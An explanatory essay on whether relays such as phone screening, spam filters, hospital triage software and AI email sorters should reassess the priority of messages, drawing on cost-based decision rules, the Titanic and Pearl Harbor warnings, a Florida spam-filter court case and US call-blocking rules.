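# Should AI intermediaries be allowed to reassess the priority of the messages they relay?

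## What it means for a relay to reassess a message's priority

Software often stands between the sender of an urgent message and the person who has to act on it, and it affects how soon that person hears of it. Phones silence calls from unknown numbers, and hospital systems rank requests for beds. Gmail, Apple Mail, Yahoo and Outlook all now summarise or sort mail with AI, according to Digital Matters' *Email Marketing in the AI Inbox* (2026). Clerks, receptionists and triage nurses did this kind of work before software, and many still do. A go-between can fail by burying a real emergency or by passing on so much that the recipient stops looking.

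Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *How to Prevent Missed Calls on Your Smartphone* warns patients that an iPhone setting, Silence Unknown Callers, can make them miss calls from their own care team. The setting silences calls from numbers that the owner has neither contacted nor saved. If a nurse calls from such a number about a dangerous blood result, the phone stays silent, as it would for a telemarketer, because the setting depends on whether the number is familiar and not on what the call is about. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* advises owners to save the number of their doctor's office. Apple also turns off call screening for 24 hours after a call to the emergency services.

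The nurse in this example is the **source**, the person or device that starts a message and, where possible, marks how urgent it is. She could not mark the urgency because an ordinary phone call has no field for it. The patient is the **recipient**, the person who is to act on the message. The phone is a **relay**, any person or system that passes messages from source to recipient. **Priority** is how soon the recipient should act, whether a label, a sound, a place in a queue or an interruption conveys it.

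A relay makes a **reassessment** when it replaces the source's judgement of priority with its own, or adds its own to the source's. A reassessment is a **downgrade** if it makes the recipient less likely to see the message in time. The most extreme downgrade is **suppression**, in which the recipient gets no notification. A **faithful relay** passes on the source's priority unchanged, while a **filtering relay** may change it. Some relays use **deferral**, handing a message whose priority is uncertain to a person instead of deciding themselves. An **AI intermediary** is a relay that uses a model to decide how to pass messages on. The iPhone setting is a filtering relay that uses a fixed rule instead of a model.

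### What a relay can do to priority

The simplest way to reassess a message's priority is to change its label. In May 2025 a general practitioner referred Mark Simpson, who had chest pain, for an urgent appointment at Blackpool Victoria Hospital. The hospital downgraded the referral to routine during triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, according to Deka Chambers' account of the inquest into his death, *Coroner's safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026). Doctors use the term **under-triage** for giving a case a lower urgency than expert judgement would.

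Software changes priority labels too. Firebase Cloud Messaging is the Google service through which app makers send notifications to Android phones, marking each message high or normal priority. Firebase's *Set and manage Android message priority* explains that the service looks at how each installed copy of an app has behaved over seven days. If high-priority messages have not produced notifications that the user can see, the service may treat later ones as normal.

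That new label can delay a message, because a normal-priority message sent to a phone in its battery-saving state may wait until the phone wakes. A message can also be delayed without anyone judging its priority. Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice on 14 November 2023 to report breathing difficulties and ask for advice. The practice replied on 17 November, asking whether he still needed an appointment, and two days later someone found him unresponsive at home. He had died of pneumonia. The coroner's report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Allan Hamilton*, concluded that he would probably not have died that day if he had seen a doctor on the 14th. The surgery had no system for tracking email queries, according to Digital Health's *Patient died after GP surgery took three days to respond to email* (2024). The inbox did not rank messages, so his email was treated as routine even though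 no software had downgraded it.

A relay can also reorder a queue. In May 2026 the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais introduced Core-MG, an AI-assisted system for managing hospital admissions. Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, aged 32, entered a small-town hospital on 2 June and deteriorated quickly. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports her family's allegation that the system scored her at 6.8 when her condition merited a 10, and that she waited five days for an intensive-care bed 300 kilometres away. She died hours after reaching it. The state health department replied that Core-MG had not fundamentally changed the criteria for managing care or searching for beds, and that bed availability and clinical need also govern the choice of hospital. According to the state's own account, Agência Minas' *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações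 com nova plataforma*, the software makes a first classification and doctors then reassess every request, which would make the score provisional. The family disputes this. Molina's sister said that doctors had lost the autonomy to decide whether a patient was gravely ill.

A summary can leave out the urgent part of a message and still appear complete. Geoff Cox, an engineering leader in Seattle, built an AI bot that turned more than 30 school emails a week, plus messages from an app, into about seven digests. In *AI Bot Cuts School Email Volume 97% to One Daily Digest*, Cross (2026) reports that Cox found the failures that mattered were silent, such as a digest that skipped a source without any sign of the omission.

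Suppression goes further, and some recipients now choose it. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, for example, lets AI agents decide which emails he needs to see. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) offers correspondents a new excuse: "my AI agent didn't flag this for me."

Finally, a relay can raise a message's priority. Melnikov and Carlberg (2012), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol Extension for Message Transfer Priorities*, defined a scale for email from -9 to 9, with 0 as the default, and allowed a mail server to raise or lower a message's priority to enforce local policy. When the recipient's time is fixed, every message that moves up a queue pushes others down.

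These operations differ in what the recipient can notice and repair.

| What the relay does | Can the recipient see it? | Can the recipient undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the label | Only if the original label travels with the message | Yes, if there is still time |
| Moves the message down a queue | Rarely; the order shows, the reasons usually do not | Yes, if the whole queue is open to view |
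| Delays the message | Afterwards, from the time of sending | No |
| Summarises away the urgent part | Only by opening the original | Yes, by reading the original |
| Suppresses the message | Not without going to look for it | Only after finding it |
| Raises the message | Yes, at once | In part; the interruption has already happened |

Whether people can tell that a relay has changed a message's priority depends largely on the system's design. An Android app can compare a message's priority when it was sent with its priority on arrival, so the app's maker can detect Firebase's downgrades, though the person using the phone may not learn of them. Melnikov and Carlberg recommended that a server that changes a priority should report the new value to the sending system.

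Where no such record exists, nobody counts the errors. Agência Minas reported a 36% fall in deaths in Core-MG's first month compared with the same period a year earlier. Yet Acessa.com's *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026) reports that, at a public hearing on 1 July 2026, state prosecutors complained that they could not obtain some indicators, including the number of patients who died while waiting for a hospital place. Without that number, outsiders cannot check the state's claim or the family's.

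### Missed emergencies, false alarms and base rates

A **missed emergency**, or false negative, is an emergency that a relay or recipient treats as routine. A **false alarm**, or false positive, is a routine or mistaken message that a relay or recipient treats as an emergency. Any relay that sorts messages will make some errors of both kinds, and adjusting it to make fewer of one kind leads it to make more of the other.

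The proportion of flagged messages that are false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all messages that are genuine emergencies. Imagine a clinic that receives 10,000 messages, 10 of them genuine emergencies. A good detector might catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag only 5% of the 9,990 routine messages, or about 500. More than 98% of its flags would then be false alarms. Cutting the error rate on routine messages to 1% would still leave about eleven false alarms for every real emergency it flagged, because routine messages so greatly outnumber emergencies.

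Only one of the roughly 9,491 unflagged messages is an emergency, which suggests that the detector is useful. A recipient who sees only the flagged messages could easily conclude that it is useless.

### The cost rule

Whether 500 false alarms are a fair price for nine emergencies depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the chance that a message is genuine, C_interrupt the cost of a needless interruption and C_miss the cost of a missed emergency. Interrupting the recipient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_interrupt, because the interruption is wasted only if the message is routine. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The relay should interrupt when silence would cost more, which rearranges to:

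p > C_interrupt / (C_interrupt + C_miss)

This is a standard result in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan gave it for machine classifiers whose different errors carry different penalties.

If missing an urgent message does 500 times as much harm as an unnecessary interruption, the relay should downgrade a message only when its chance of being urgent is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. Even a message that is 99% likely to be routine keeps its priority.

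In the imaginary clinic, a flagged message has a 1.8% chance of being genuine and an unflagged one about 0.01%. If one miss is as bad as 500 needless interruptions, the relay should pass on the flagged messages and downgrade the rest. Filtering this way produces about 500 false alarms and one miss, which together are as bad as roughly 1,000 needless interruptions, while interrupting for every message would cause 9,990. Interrupting for every message becomes the better policy if a miss is worse than about 9,500 needless interruptions, and many people would rate a death as worse than that.

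The arithmetic treats all interruptions as equally disruptive. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) weighs the disruption from a computer alert against its benefit. It instead assigns a level of disruption to each combination of alert and state of attention, then averages over the states the user is likely to be in. People also differed in a study described in *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the research. Some phone users did not mind interruptions at work, while others found them significantly disruptive.

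A more serious problem is **alarm fatigue**, in which people exposed to too many alarms respond more slowly or not at all. The formula is accurate only if a genuine message gets the same attention as if it had come alone. At the 0.2% threshold, a recipient might face 500 false alarms for one genuine message, and the resulting fatigue can cause them to miss a real emergency.

Senders also exaggerate priority when it gets them faster attention. Firebase advises app makers to mark chat messages and food delivery updates as high priority, which ranks them equally with more serious messages. Melnikov and Carlberg anticipated this problem and forbade servers to accept raised priorities from untrusted senders. Honest senders also make mistakes. At one English GP practice, patients using an online enquiry service had to choose a stream for their own message, and the headings did not always make clear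 whether a doctor or the administrative team would read it, according to the coroner's report *Stephen Stringer* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary).

The relay never knows p, so it has to estimate it. Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center used real emergency-department records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked AI models whom to see first, then changed a single detail. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that across 221,556 tests, one stigmatising detail moved some high-risk patients down the queue. With a threshold as low as 0.2%, even a small error can put an estimate on the wrong side. Checking the estimate is also slow, because telling a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk takes the outcomes of thousands of messages.

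The evidence behind an estimate may also measure something other than urgency. In 2021 the maker of an alert system for care-home nurses worried that Google's service would downgrade its calls, because nurses busy with one resident did not always tap the notification about another. It had seen no downgrade so far (Marko, 2021, *Cloud Messaging high priority limitation*). Someone replied on the developers' forum that the service would not demote an app that used high priority as intended, but that it was not meant to be critical infrastructure and the company should have other ways of reaching the nurses.

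### Two positions

One position is that a relay should pass on a message's priority as the source set it and let the recipient decide what to do about it. The relay may add its own opinion, provided that it leaves the original marking intact and that the opinion does not delay or hide the message. On this view, if a source marks too many messages urgent, the source and the recipient should settle the problem between them.

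The other position is that a relay should filter messages. It should estimate how likely each message is to be genuine and weigh the harm of missing it against the disruption of interrupting someone. It should then raise or lower the message's priority, or hold the message back, whatever label the source gave it. If the estimate is too uncertain to act on, the relay can leave the decision to a person.

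## Older rules on who sets a message's priority: telegraph, military traffic and email

By 1912 ships' radio operators worked under written rules on priority. Guglielmo Marconi, whose company supplied the radio equipment and operators on the *Titanic*, described the rules to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry into the ship's loss. According to the inquiry's *Testimony of Guglielmo Marconi*, distress calls came first, followed by messages from the Admiralty and other governments. After those, two stations in contact exchanged messages about navigation, then messages about the radio service itself, and finally passengers' private messages.

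The company also limited who could claim a high place in this order. An operator could send a distress call only on the orders of the captain of the ship in trouble, or to repeat another ship's call. The captain had to sign every navigation message. Marconi agreed that the signature mattered because such messages got priority, and that it helped establish who was responsible. An operator further along the route did not need to judge whether a message deserved its place, because a named officer had vouched for it.

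### The *Mesaba*'s ice warning, 1912

At 9.40 p.m. on 14 April 1912 the steamer *Mesaba* radioed the *Titanic* the position of heavy pack ice and many large icebergs. The *Titanic* struck an iceberg two hours later. The inquiry's *Account of Ship's Journey across the Atlantic* concluded that the warning clearly indicated ice in the immediate vicinity, and that it never reached the captain or any of his officers. Phillips, the operator on duty, had been busy since eight o'clock sending passengers' messages to the shore station at Cape Race. The inquiry thought he had probably not grasped the warning's importance and had put it aside until he was less busy.

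Phillips died in the sinking, so nobody could ask him about the message afterwards. Charles Lightoller, the ship's second officer, later wrote that Phillips told him, as they stood on an upturned boat, that he had put the message under a paperweight until he finished what he was doing. Winship, a contributor to a *Titanic* history forum, has transcribed the passage. A critic quoted in *The Loss of the Titanic* asked why Lightoller had not told the inquiry this. The question is fair, because Lightoller was positive in the inquiry's *Testimony of Charles H. Lightoller, recalled* that he had never heard anything about the message.

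Phillips may not strictly have broken the rules, even though navigation messages outranked passengers' messages. The order of priority governed what two stations sent each other, and the *Mesaba*'s warning had already arrived. Only custom governed its delivery to the bridge. Lightoller said operators sent messages straight there, and anything addressed to the captain went to him in person if he was nearby. In the inquiry's *Testimony of George E. Turnbull, cont*, Turnbull, the Marconi company's deputy manager, agreed that the operator alone determined whether officers saw a message that the ship was passing on. The operator also worked for a company that charged for private messages. In the inquiry's *Testimony of George E. Turnbull, recalled*, Turnbull accepted that Phillips had been right to attend to the paid traffic.

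The *Mesaba*'s ice warning might have reached the *Titanic*'s captain if it had been sent in a different form. A captain writing to another about navigation could use the prefix MSG, for "master service message", according to the inquiry's *Testimony of George E. Turnbull*. The receiving captain had to acknowledge an MSG himself (Lee, 2014, *Titanic Lessons for Emergency Radio*). The *Mesaba*'s message instead carried the prefix "Ice Report" and was addressed to the *Titanic* "and all east-bound ships", although the *Titanic* was sailing west. The *Mesaba*'s operator recalled that the *Titanic*'s radio room answered "Received, thanks", and that he then waited for a reply from the captain, which never came (*Testimony of Stanley H. Adams*, 1912). The prefix is open to some doubt, because Mooneyhan, an amateur researcher, reports finding a second copy of the message marked "SG".

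The fate of the other ice messages gives some idea of how much the form mattered.

| Sent by | Addressed to | Did it reach the officers? |
|---|---|---|
| *La Touraine*, 12 April | Captain of the *Titanic* | Yes; Captain Smith replied 35 minutes later |
| *Caronia*, 14 April | Captain of the *Titanic* | Yes; Smith acknowledged it and showed it to Lightoller |
| *Baltic*, 14 April | Captain Smith | Yes; Smith gave it to the shipping line's managing director, who kept it until the evening |
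| *Amerika*, 14 April | Hydrographic Office in Washington, by way of the *Titanic* | No |
| *Californian*, 14 April | Captain of the *Antillian*, another ship | Yes, according to the operator who overheard it |
| *Mesaba*, 14 April | The *Titanic* and all east-bound ships | No |

All three messages addressed to the captain reached him. The MSG prefix alone did not guarantee delivery. The *Amerika*'s message also had it, and as far as the inquiry could tell, nobody outside the radio room heard of that message. The *Californian*'s warning got through by luck. Harold Bride, the junior operator, did not take it when the *Californian* first called him, because he was writing up the accounts. He then overheard the *Californian* sending it to another ship and, according to the inquiry's *Testimony of Harold S. Bride, recalled*, delivered it to the bridge in about two minutes. When a message did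 not name the captain, its delivery depended on how the operator judged it and how busy he was.

It is less clear that the *Mesaba*'s warning would have saved the ship. The inquiry said only that it would "perhaps have affected the navigation". Captain Smith and three of his officers already knew they were entering a region of ice, and Lightoller had told the lookouts to watch for it. Lightoller still called the message one of the utmost importance and thought the captain would have brought it to the bridge himself. At about eleven o'clock the *Californian* called again to report she had stopped, surrounded by ice. Her signal was drowning out Cape Race, and the *Titanic*'s operator told her to "keep out".

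### General Marshall's warning, 1941

On the morning of 7 December 1941, General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, wrote a warning to his overseas commanders, including General Walter Short in Hawaii. He told them that Japan would present what amounted to an ultimatum at 1 p.m. Washington time, and that its representatives had orders to destroy their code machine. He said he did not know what the hour meant, but told them to be on the alert.

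The Army board that later investigated traced the message's delivery in findings reproduced as ibiblio's *Critical Period*. The War Department's own radio could not get through to Hawaii. Colonel French, who ran the department's message traffic, chose commercial telegraph as the fastest route and estimated it would take 30 to 45 minutes. The message reached Honolulu at 7.33 a.m., 22 minutes before the Japanese attack began. The Army's signal office there received it at 11.45 a.m., and the decoded text reached Short's headquarters at 2.58 p.m.

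Like the *Mesaba*'s warning, the warning to Fort Shafter crossed the ocean in time but stalled close to its recipient. *Pearl Harbor*, a history on an amateur radio website, explains that RCA, which handled the radio leg, had installed a teleprinter link to the Army's headquarters at Fort Shafter, but the link was not working yet. A messenger was carrying the warning there by motorcycle when the bombing began.

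Nobody on this route had decided the message was routine. French carried it to the teleprinter operator himself. Marshall told a congressional committee that he learned only later how the message had travelled, according to TimeGhost's *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945).

The board blamed the War Department for relying on a single channel. A scrambled telephone call to Hawaii usually took 10 or 15 minutes, but Marshall avoided the telephone partly because he feared a leak. The FBI's radio could pass a coded message in about 20 minutes. French sometimes used the Navy's transmitter, which was more powerful than the Army's, but he did not ask about it that morning. A relay can therefore treat a message as urgently as the sender intended and still fail, and the sender will not find out in time unless the recipient confirms that the message has arrived.

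Officers in Washington had also held warnings back before they reached any relay. In early December, Colonels Bratton and Sadtler pressed for commanders overseas to be given a fuller picture of the danger. Their superiors refused because they thought the commanders had been told enough. When Marshall read his final warning to Admiral Stark, the head of the Navy, Stark at first thought it might confuse commanders who were already on alert. He soon rang back and asked Marshall to have it shown to naval officers too. The worry about sending another warning was reasonable, since repeated warnings can tire their readers. But Short had responded to the previous warning by preparing only for sabotage, and nobody in Washington objected when he reported this.

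### Two officers who dismissed an alarm

At 7.02 that same morning, two privates at a radar station on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, detected a large group of aircraft 132 miles away. They telephoned the centre that collected such reports. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who had come for training and was on his second tour of duty. He apparently thought the aircraft were American bombers due from the mainland, and told the privates, in substance, to forget it.

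The board called Tyler's action indefensible, reasoning that he lacked the knowledge to judge the report and should have found someone who had it. Short testified that a warning from Tyler would have left time to disperse the aircraft on the ground, though not to get them into the air.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, made a similar judgement late in the Cold War and was right. He was on duty at an early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles than the handful the system showed, and ground radar had not confirmed them. He later admitted he had not been certain.

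Petrov had better grounds than Tyler because he knew the warning system well and could compare its output with a second kind of sensor. He also told his superiors his conclusion, while Tyler's decision ended the matter. But one correct call doesn't show how often Petrov's reasoning would be wrong, and that reasoning would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike.

A false alarm would also have done much less harm in Tyler's case than in Petrov's. Tyler's would have taken up part of a Sunday morning for some pilots and gunners, while Petrov's could have helped to start a nuclear war. Under the cost rule, even a slight chance of an attack was enough for Tyler to pass the alarm on. If a mistaken retaliation is about as bad as a missed attack, Petrov needed a probability of about one half, so he could be right to call the alarm false without being sure that it was.

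### Who vouches for the label

Allied armed forces give each message one of four precedences, in rising order of urgency: routine, priority, immediate or flash. The originator, the person or office with authority to send the message, chooses the precedence. Flash is for extremely urgent messages, such as a first report of contact with the enemy. Relay stations handle higher-precedence messages first and interrupt lower-precedence traffic for a flash message. Their staff do not change a message's precedence based on what they think of its contents.

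This arrangement resembles Marconi's rule about captains' signatures, and it works for the same reason. Every message has an identifiable originator, whose superiors can object if everything goes out as flash. This accountability discourages senders from exaggerating a message's priority, but it doesn't help when a message arrives with the wrong label or none, as the *Mesaba*'s did even though its captain was identifiable.

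Any email sender can set the importance header, which makes many mail programs show a red exclamation mark, and nobody has to approve it. A marketing company can mark a sale as important as easily as a hospital can mark a test result. Senders lose nothing by using the marking, so it gives the recipient little information, and spam filters have to look for other evidence. Senders have the same reason to exaggerate when an AI assistant sorts the recipient's mail.

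Melnikov and Carlberg's priority extension for mail servers addresses a separate question: how quickly servers should transfer a message. Under their standard, the sender's priority value is a request, which a server can overrule under its local policy and must overrule when an untrusted sender asks for faster handling. A server that changes the value should still accept the message and reply with a status code meaning "requested priority was changed", followed by the new value. That reply goes to the sending system, so the people at either end may never see it.

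Each packet of data sent over the internet has a small field in which the sender can request faster handling. A network operator can check and change this field when traffic enters from outside, because otherwise any sender could mark all its traffic as urgent and crowd out everyone else's. Routers inside the network then follow the marks without reassessing them.

A hospital could run its internal messages on this plan, checking who may use each level of urgency and then relaying staff members' labels unchanged. Mail from the public is harder to handle this way. A border router can limit how much urgent traffic a customer sends, but it cannot identify which packets matter, and a patient writing to a clinic for the first time has no record that would justify trust or suspicion.

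## Spam filters and phone call screening

Email providers constantly handle mail from strangers. Their spam filters give little weight to the sender's own urgency marking and estimate the chance that a message is unwanted. That estimate affects whether and how soon the recipient sees the message.

### How a filter scores a message

The first checks can happen before the filter analyzes the message's text. When a sending server connects, the receiving server can look up its internet address on a blocklist, a shared register of addresses known for sending spam. The receiving server also checks whether the message really comes from its stated domain, such as a hospital's. A standard called SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the owner tell other servers what to do with mail that fails the checks.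 A message that passes may still be spam, because a spammer can register a domain and sign its mail correctly.

The filter then examines the wording, links and attachments, along with the sender's history, including how often earlier recipients marked its mail as spam. One long-established method of combining these clues, the naive Bayes classifier, multiplies odds. If clue number i is r_i times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, then:

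odds of spam = prior odds × r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

Suppose half of a patient's incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 1 to 1. A hospital that has never written to her before sends a test result, in a message with the word "urgent", a link to a login page and a valid signature. Suppose also that the word "urgent" is four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, a link to a login page five times, and an unfamiliar sender three times. A valid signature is four times as common in legitimate mail, so it multiplies the odds by a quarter. The odds of spam are then 4 × 5 × 3 × ¼, or 15 to 1, which is a 94% chance.

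The numbers are invented, but honest senders do face this problem. Spammers write "urgent" because it gets attention, so the filter counts the word against a hospital whose message really is urgent. The method also treats the clues as independent. Phishing messages, which try to steal passwords, often combine urgent wording with a login link, so the filter may count much the same evidence twice and overestimate the chance that a message is spam. Large providers use models that can learn such overlaps, but they still compare the model's score with a threshold.

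The filter's score leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. To minimize expected harm, the filter should deliver a message with a 1-in-16 chance of being genuine if missing it would be more than 15 times as bad as reading an unwanted email. Missing a dangerous test result would easily be that bad. But the filter can't deliver everything that looks like a test result, because phishers would then imitate test results.

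### What happens after the score

Two filters can give a message the same score and do very different things with it.

| What the receiving system does | What the sender's server learns | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the message during the connection | Gets an error | Nothing, unless the sender finds another way |
| Delivers it to the inbox | Server accepted it | Read it |
| Moves it to the junk folder | Server accepted it | Find it by looking, until the system empties the folder |
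| Holds it in quarantine | Server accepted it | Ask for its release, if they know it is there |
| Deletes it silently | Server accepted it | Nothing |

A sender cannot tell the last four outcomes apart. The receiving server has already accepted the message, and it cannot safely send an error afterwards because spammers forge return addresses and the error might go to a stranger. Refusal is harsher than the junk folder in that the recipient never gets the message, but an honest sender finds out and can phone instead.

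If a firm receives 50,000 legitimate emails a year and its spam filter wrongly flags one in every thousand, the filter will flag 50 genuine messages. The firm would lose all 50 if the filter deleted them, but only five if the filter moved them to a junk folder and someone who skimmed it every day spotted nine in ten. A filter that deletes messages would have to wrongly flag a tenth as many to do as well. The junk folder also lets the firm count the filter's mistakes, whereas a firm that deletes suspected spam and keeps no records cannot know how many genuine messages it is losing.

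Genuine messages are easy to miss in a junk folder. If the same firm receives 50,000 spam messages a year, the person skimming the folder will find about one genuine message per thousand, and few people stay alert at that rate. A firm could reasonably refuse the most obvious spam outright so that the folder holds only doubtful messages and stays short enough to read.

Turning the filter off would be worse for most people. At three seconds per message, the firm's staff would spend about 42 hours a year deleting spam, and they would delete some genuine messages by mistake. They would also see every phishing attempt. A fair assessment would compare the filter's errors with those a tired person would make sorting a full inbox.

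Industry figures are a weaker measure of filter errors than they appear. According to Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says*, Validity, a company that tracks email delivery for marketers, reported that Gmail's inbox placement fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The share of mail missing the inbox doubled, from about 9% to 18%. Marketers may count all of that mail as wrongly filtered, but many recipients would be glad that some of it was kept out of their inboxes.

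### The court order that a law firm never saw

In March 2014 a Florida trial court ordered Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a case about the compulsory purchase of land. *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*, by the lawyers' insurer LMICK, puts the fees as high as $1,000,000. Two days after the order, at 7.28 p.m., the court clerk's system emailed it to the utility's lawyers, Odom & Barlow. The firm said it received no notice of the order until the time to appeal had run out. In May it asked the trial court to reissue the order so that the appeal period would restart.

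The court refused, and the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). Much of the judgment concerns the firm's Microsoft Exchange mail server, which had a built-in spam filter. In 2011, about two months after the firm installed the server, someone set the filter to delete suspected spam permanently without telling the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's IT consultant, advised against this because he considered the filter very unreliable. He recommended paying an outside company to filter the mail instead, but Richard Barlow, one of the firm's lawyers, did not want to spend the extra money.

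Someone had switched off the server's logs of incoming mail to save disk space, and the server had no backup. An expert who searched the server and five workstations found neither the emails nor any sign that anyone had destroyed them.

Nobody proved that the filter deleted the order, though Hankins called it possible. The clerk's records showed that the firm's server had accepted the message without an error, and another expert compared that acceptance to putting a letter in a mailbox. The firm had full control over the filtering, which came afterwards. The missing logs might have shown whether the message had arrived.

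Florida courts can set aside an order because of "excusable neglect", which covers honest mistakes such as a clerical error or a system failure. The appeal court held that the trial court could reasonably find that this case instead involved a conscious decision to save money by using a defective email system without safeguards. Such a decision could not count as excusable neglect.

The judges also looked at what the firm could have done without the email. The order came more than a year after the hearing, and during that time a paralegal on the other side checked the court's website every three weeks. Joe Fixel, the opposing lawyer, suggested that both sides ask the judge for a conference to make sure the case had not been forgotten. Barlow refused. If Odom & Barlow had checked the website as the paralegal did, the firm would have learned of the order in time to appeal.

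The result is hard on the utility, which lost its appeal because of settings on its lawyers' server. But the alternative would have been hard on the other side. If a party could reopen an order by showing that its own filter might have deleted the notice, a firm with poor records could escape a deadline more easily than a careful one.

American courts have been no more lenient about junk folders. The judgment cites *PNC Bank v. Lucmaur* (2015), in which a lawyer's email service marked a court notice as spam. The court refused to reopen the case because the lawyer could have checked its public record. Anyone involved in a case can also learn of an order from the court's list of filings, but many urgent messages have no such backup.

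A medical referral, for example, may have no public record for the patient to check. Richard James Moss saw his GP in England on 15 March 2024 with intermittent chest discomfort, and the GP intended to refer him to a rapid-access chest pain clinic. He was found dead of a heart attack on 29 May, and nobody had yet acted on the referral, according to the coroner's report as reproduced by InquestIQ. The coroner could not determine that acting on it would have changed the outcome. The report's account of the circumstances does not mention a spam filter, and one may well not have been involved. But a patient at home could not have known whether the referral was in a junk folder, was in a long queue, or had never been sent.

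### Which phone calls US companies may block

Phone companies filter calls for the same reason email providers filter mail, and they run the same risk of blocking something important. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* points out that people want many automated calls, such as school closure notices, medical appointment reminders and emergency messages. US regulators have therefore set detailed conditions on blocking.

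In November 2017, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules that let phone companies block certain calls but barred them from blocking calls to 911. It then only encouraged companies to offer a simple way of finding and correcting mistakes. The rules have since grown, and were last amended in August 2025, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Some of the blocking needs almost no judgement. Companies must block calls that appear to come from a number on a reasonable "do-not-originate" list. The list can include invalid numbers, numbers that no company has been assigned, and numbers whose owners use them only to receive calls. Many government agencies have receive-only numbers. A call that displays a listed number is almost certainly fraudulent, whatever the caller says, so blocking it almost never affects honest callers. The law firm Mintz (2025)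 reported that the FCC considered the method especially useful in tax season, when fraudsters call about tax returns.

The company that delivers a call may also block it based on an estimate that it is unwanted, if the estimate comes from "reasonable analytics" and the customer can opt out and has enough information to decide. The company must apply the analytics without discriminating between callers and charge nothing extra for the blocking. It can block without offering an opt-out only if the call belongs to a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal. In that case, people must oversee the blocking, and the company must stop as soon as it knows the calls are likely to be lawful.

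A company may not block an emergency call to 911 under any of these provisions, but it need only make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid blocking calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. The difference makes practical sense because a phone company can recognise a call to 911 from the digits dialled. To recognise a call from an emergency centre, it needs an accurate list of the centres' numbers and must trust that the displayed number is real. Fraudsters can fake displayed numbers, and a guarantee that emergency numbers would always get through would give them a reason to fake those.

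But when a caller is cut off, the dispatcher's return call has only the weaker protection. A hospital calling from an ordinary line has no special protection under these two provisions, even if the call is about a dangerous blood result.

The rules help people more after a mistake than email systems usually do. A company that blocks a call on the basis of analytics must immediately send back a code showing that it has done so. The FCC has required the code 603+ on internet-based networks because, as Mintz explained, it thought this code would best let callers know about the blocking and get errors corrected. Each company must also publish a contact for complaints and promptly stop blocking a caller once it accepts that the block was wrong. Customers can request a free list of the calls that an opt-in or opt-out blocking service has stopped in the previous 28 days, and the company must supply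 it within three business days.

A nurse whose call fails with a code has a chance to try another number, although her hospital's phone system may not show her the code and she may not understand it. The recipient's list of blocked calls is much less useful in an emergency, because the recipient has to request it and it could take three business days to arrive. The list also need not include calls that the company blocked, without offering an opt-out, as highly likely to be illegal.

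### Asking callers why they are calling

The FCC's rules apply to phone companies, but many recipients' phones now screen calls too. iOS 26, the iPhone software that Apple released in 2025, added a setting called Ask Reason for Calling. The phone answers a call from an unsaved number, and an automated voice asks for the caller's name and reason for calling. The phone rings only after the caller replies, and it shows the reply so that the owner can decide whether to answer, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

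Google introduced call screening on its Pixel phones in 2018, before Apple added it to the iPhone, according to *Apple's iOS 26 Call Screening* by Hiya, which sells a competing service. Hiya adds that iPhone owners have to turn the feature on themselves.

Call screening lets callers signal urgency, which an ordinary phone call does not. A nurse can say that she is ringing about a blood result, and the patient will see her words before deciding whether to pick up. This is much better than silencing every unknown number, because the phone gathers evidence about the call and defers to its owner on whether to answer. However, the phone does not verify what callers say, so a fraudster can also claim to be a nurse.

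The system works only if the caller cooperates. Some callers will hang up when a machine answers, and an automated reminder from a clinic may not respond to the question. The voice uses the phone's default language, which the caller may not speak. Make Tech Easier's *Don't Have Call Screening in iOS 26?* found that transcripts of local callers could be jumbled or wrong even when the callers spoke English. The owner can still listen to the full message in voicemail, but that does little to help them decide whether to answer.

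One user's tests suggest a more serious problem. *PSA*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes what happened when the user called a locked iPhone from an unknown number and hung up without answering the screening questions. The iPhone showed the screening on its lock screen but did not light up, and afterwards it showed no missed-call notification and no badge on the phone app. The call appeared only in the iPhone's list of calls, although a linked Mac did show a notification. When the caller answered the questions, the iPhone rang normally and later showed a missed-call notification with a transcript.

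These problems come from a user's report and have not been acknowledged as a fault. The user tested a trial version of iOS 26.1 and said the problems had also occurred on iOS 26.0. Later versions may behave differently. If the report is right, a caller who hung up at the prompt was worse off than one who rang an unscreened phone and got no answer, since that phone would at least have shown a missed call. A small change to the notification would fix this without letting any more calls ring.

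Apple's other settings all send the caller to voicemail, as with any unanswered call, but they differ in how easily the owner can find the call later. One leaves silenced calls in the list of recent calls. Another moves unknown callers from that list to a separate one. A third silences calls that the phone company has identified as possible spam or fraud and puts them in a spam list. An owner who has all of these on may have to check several places for a missed call from a hospital.

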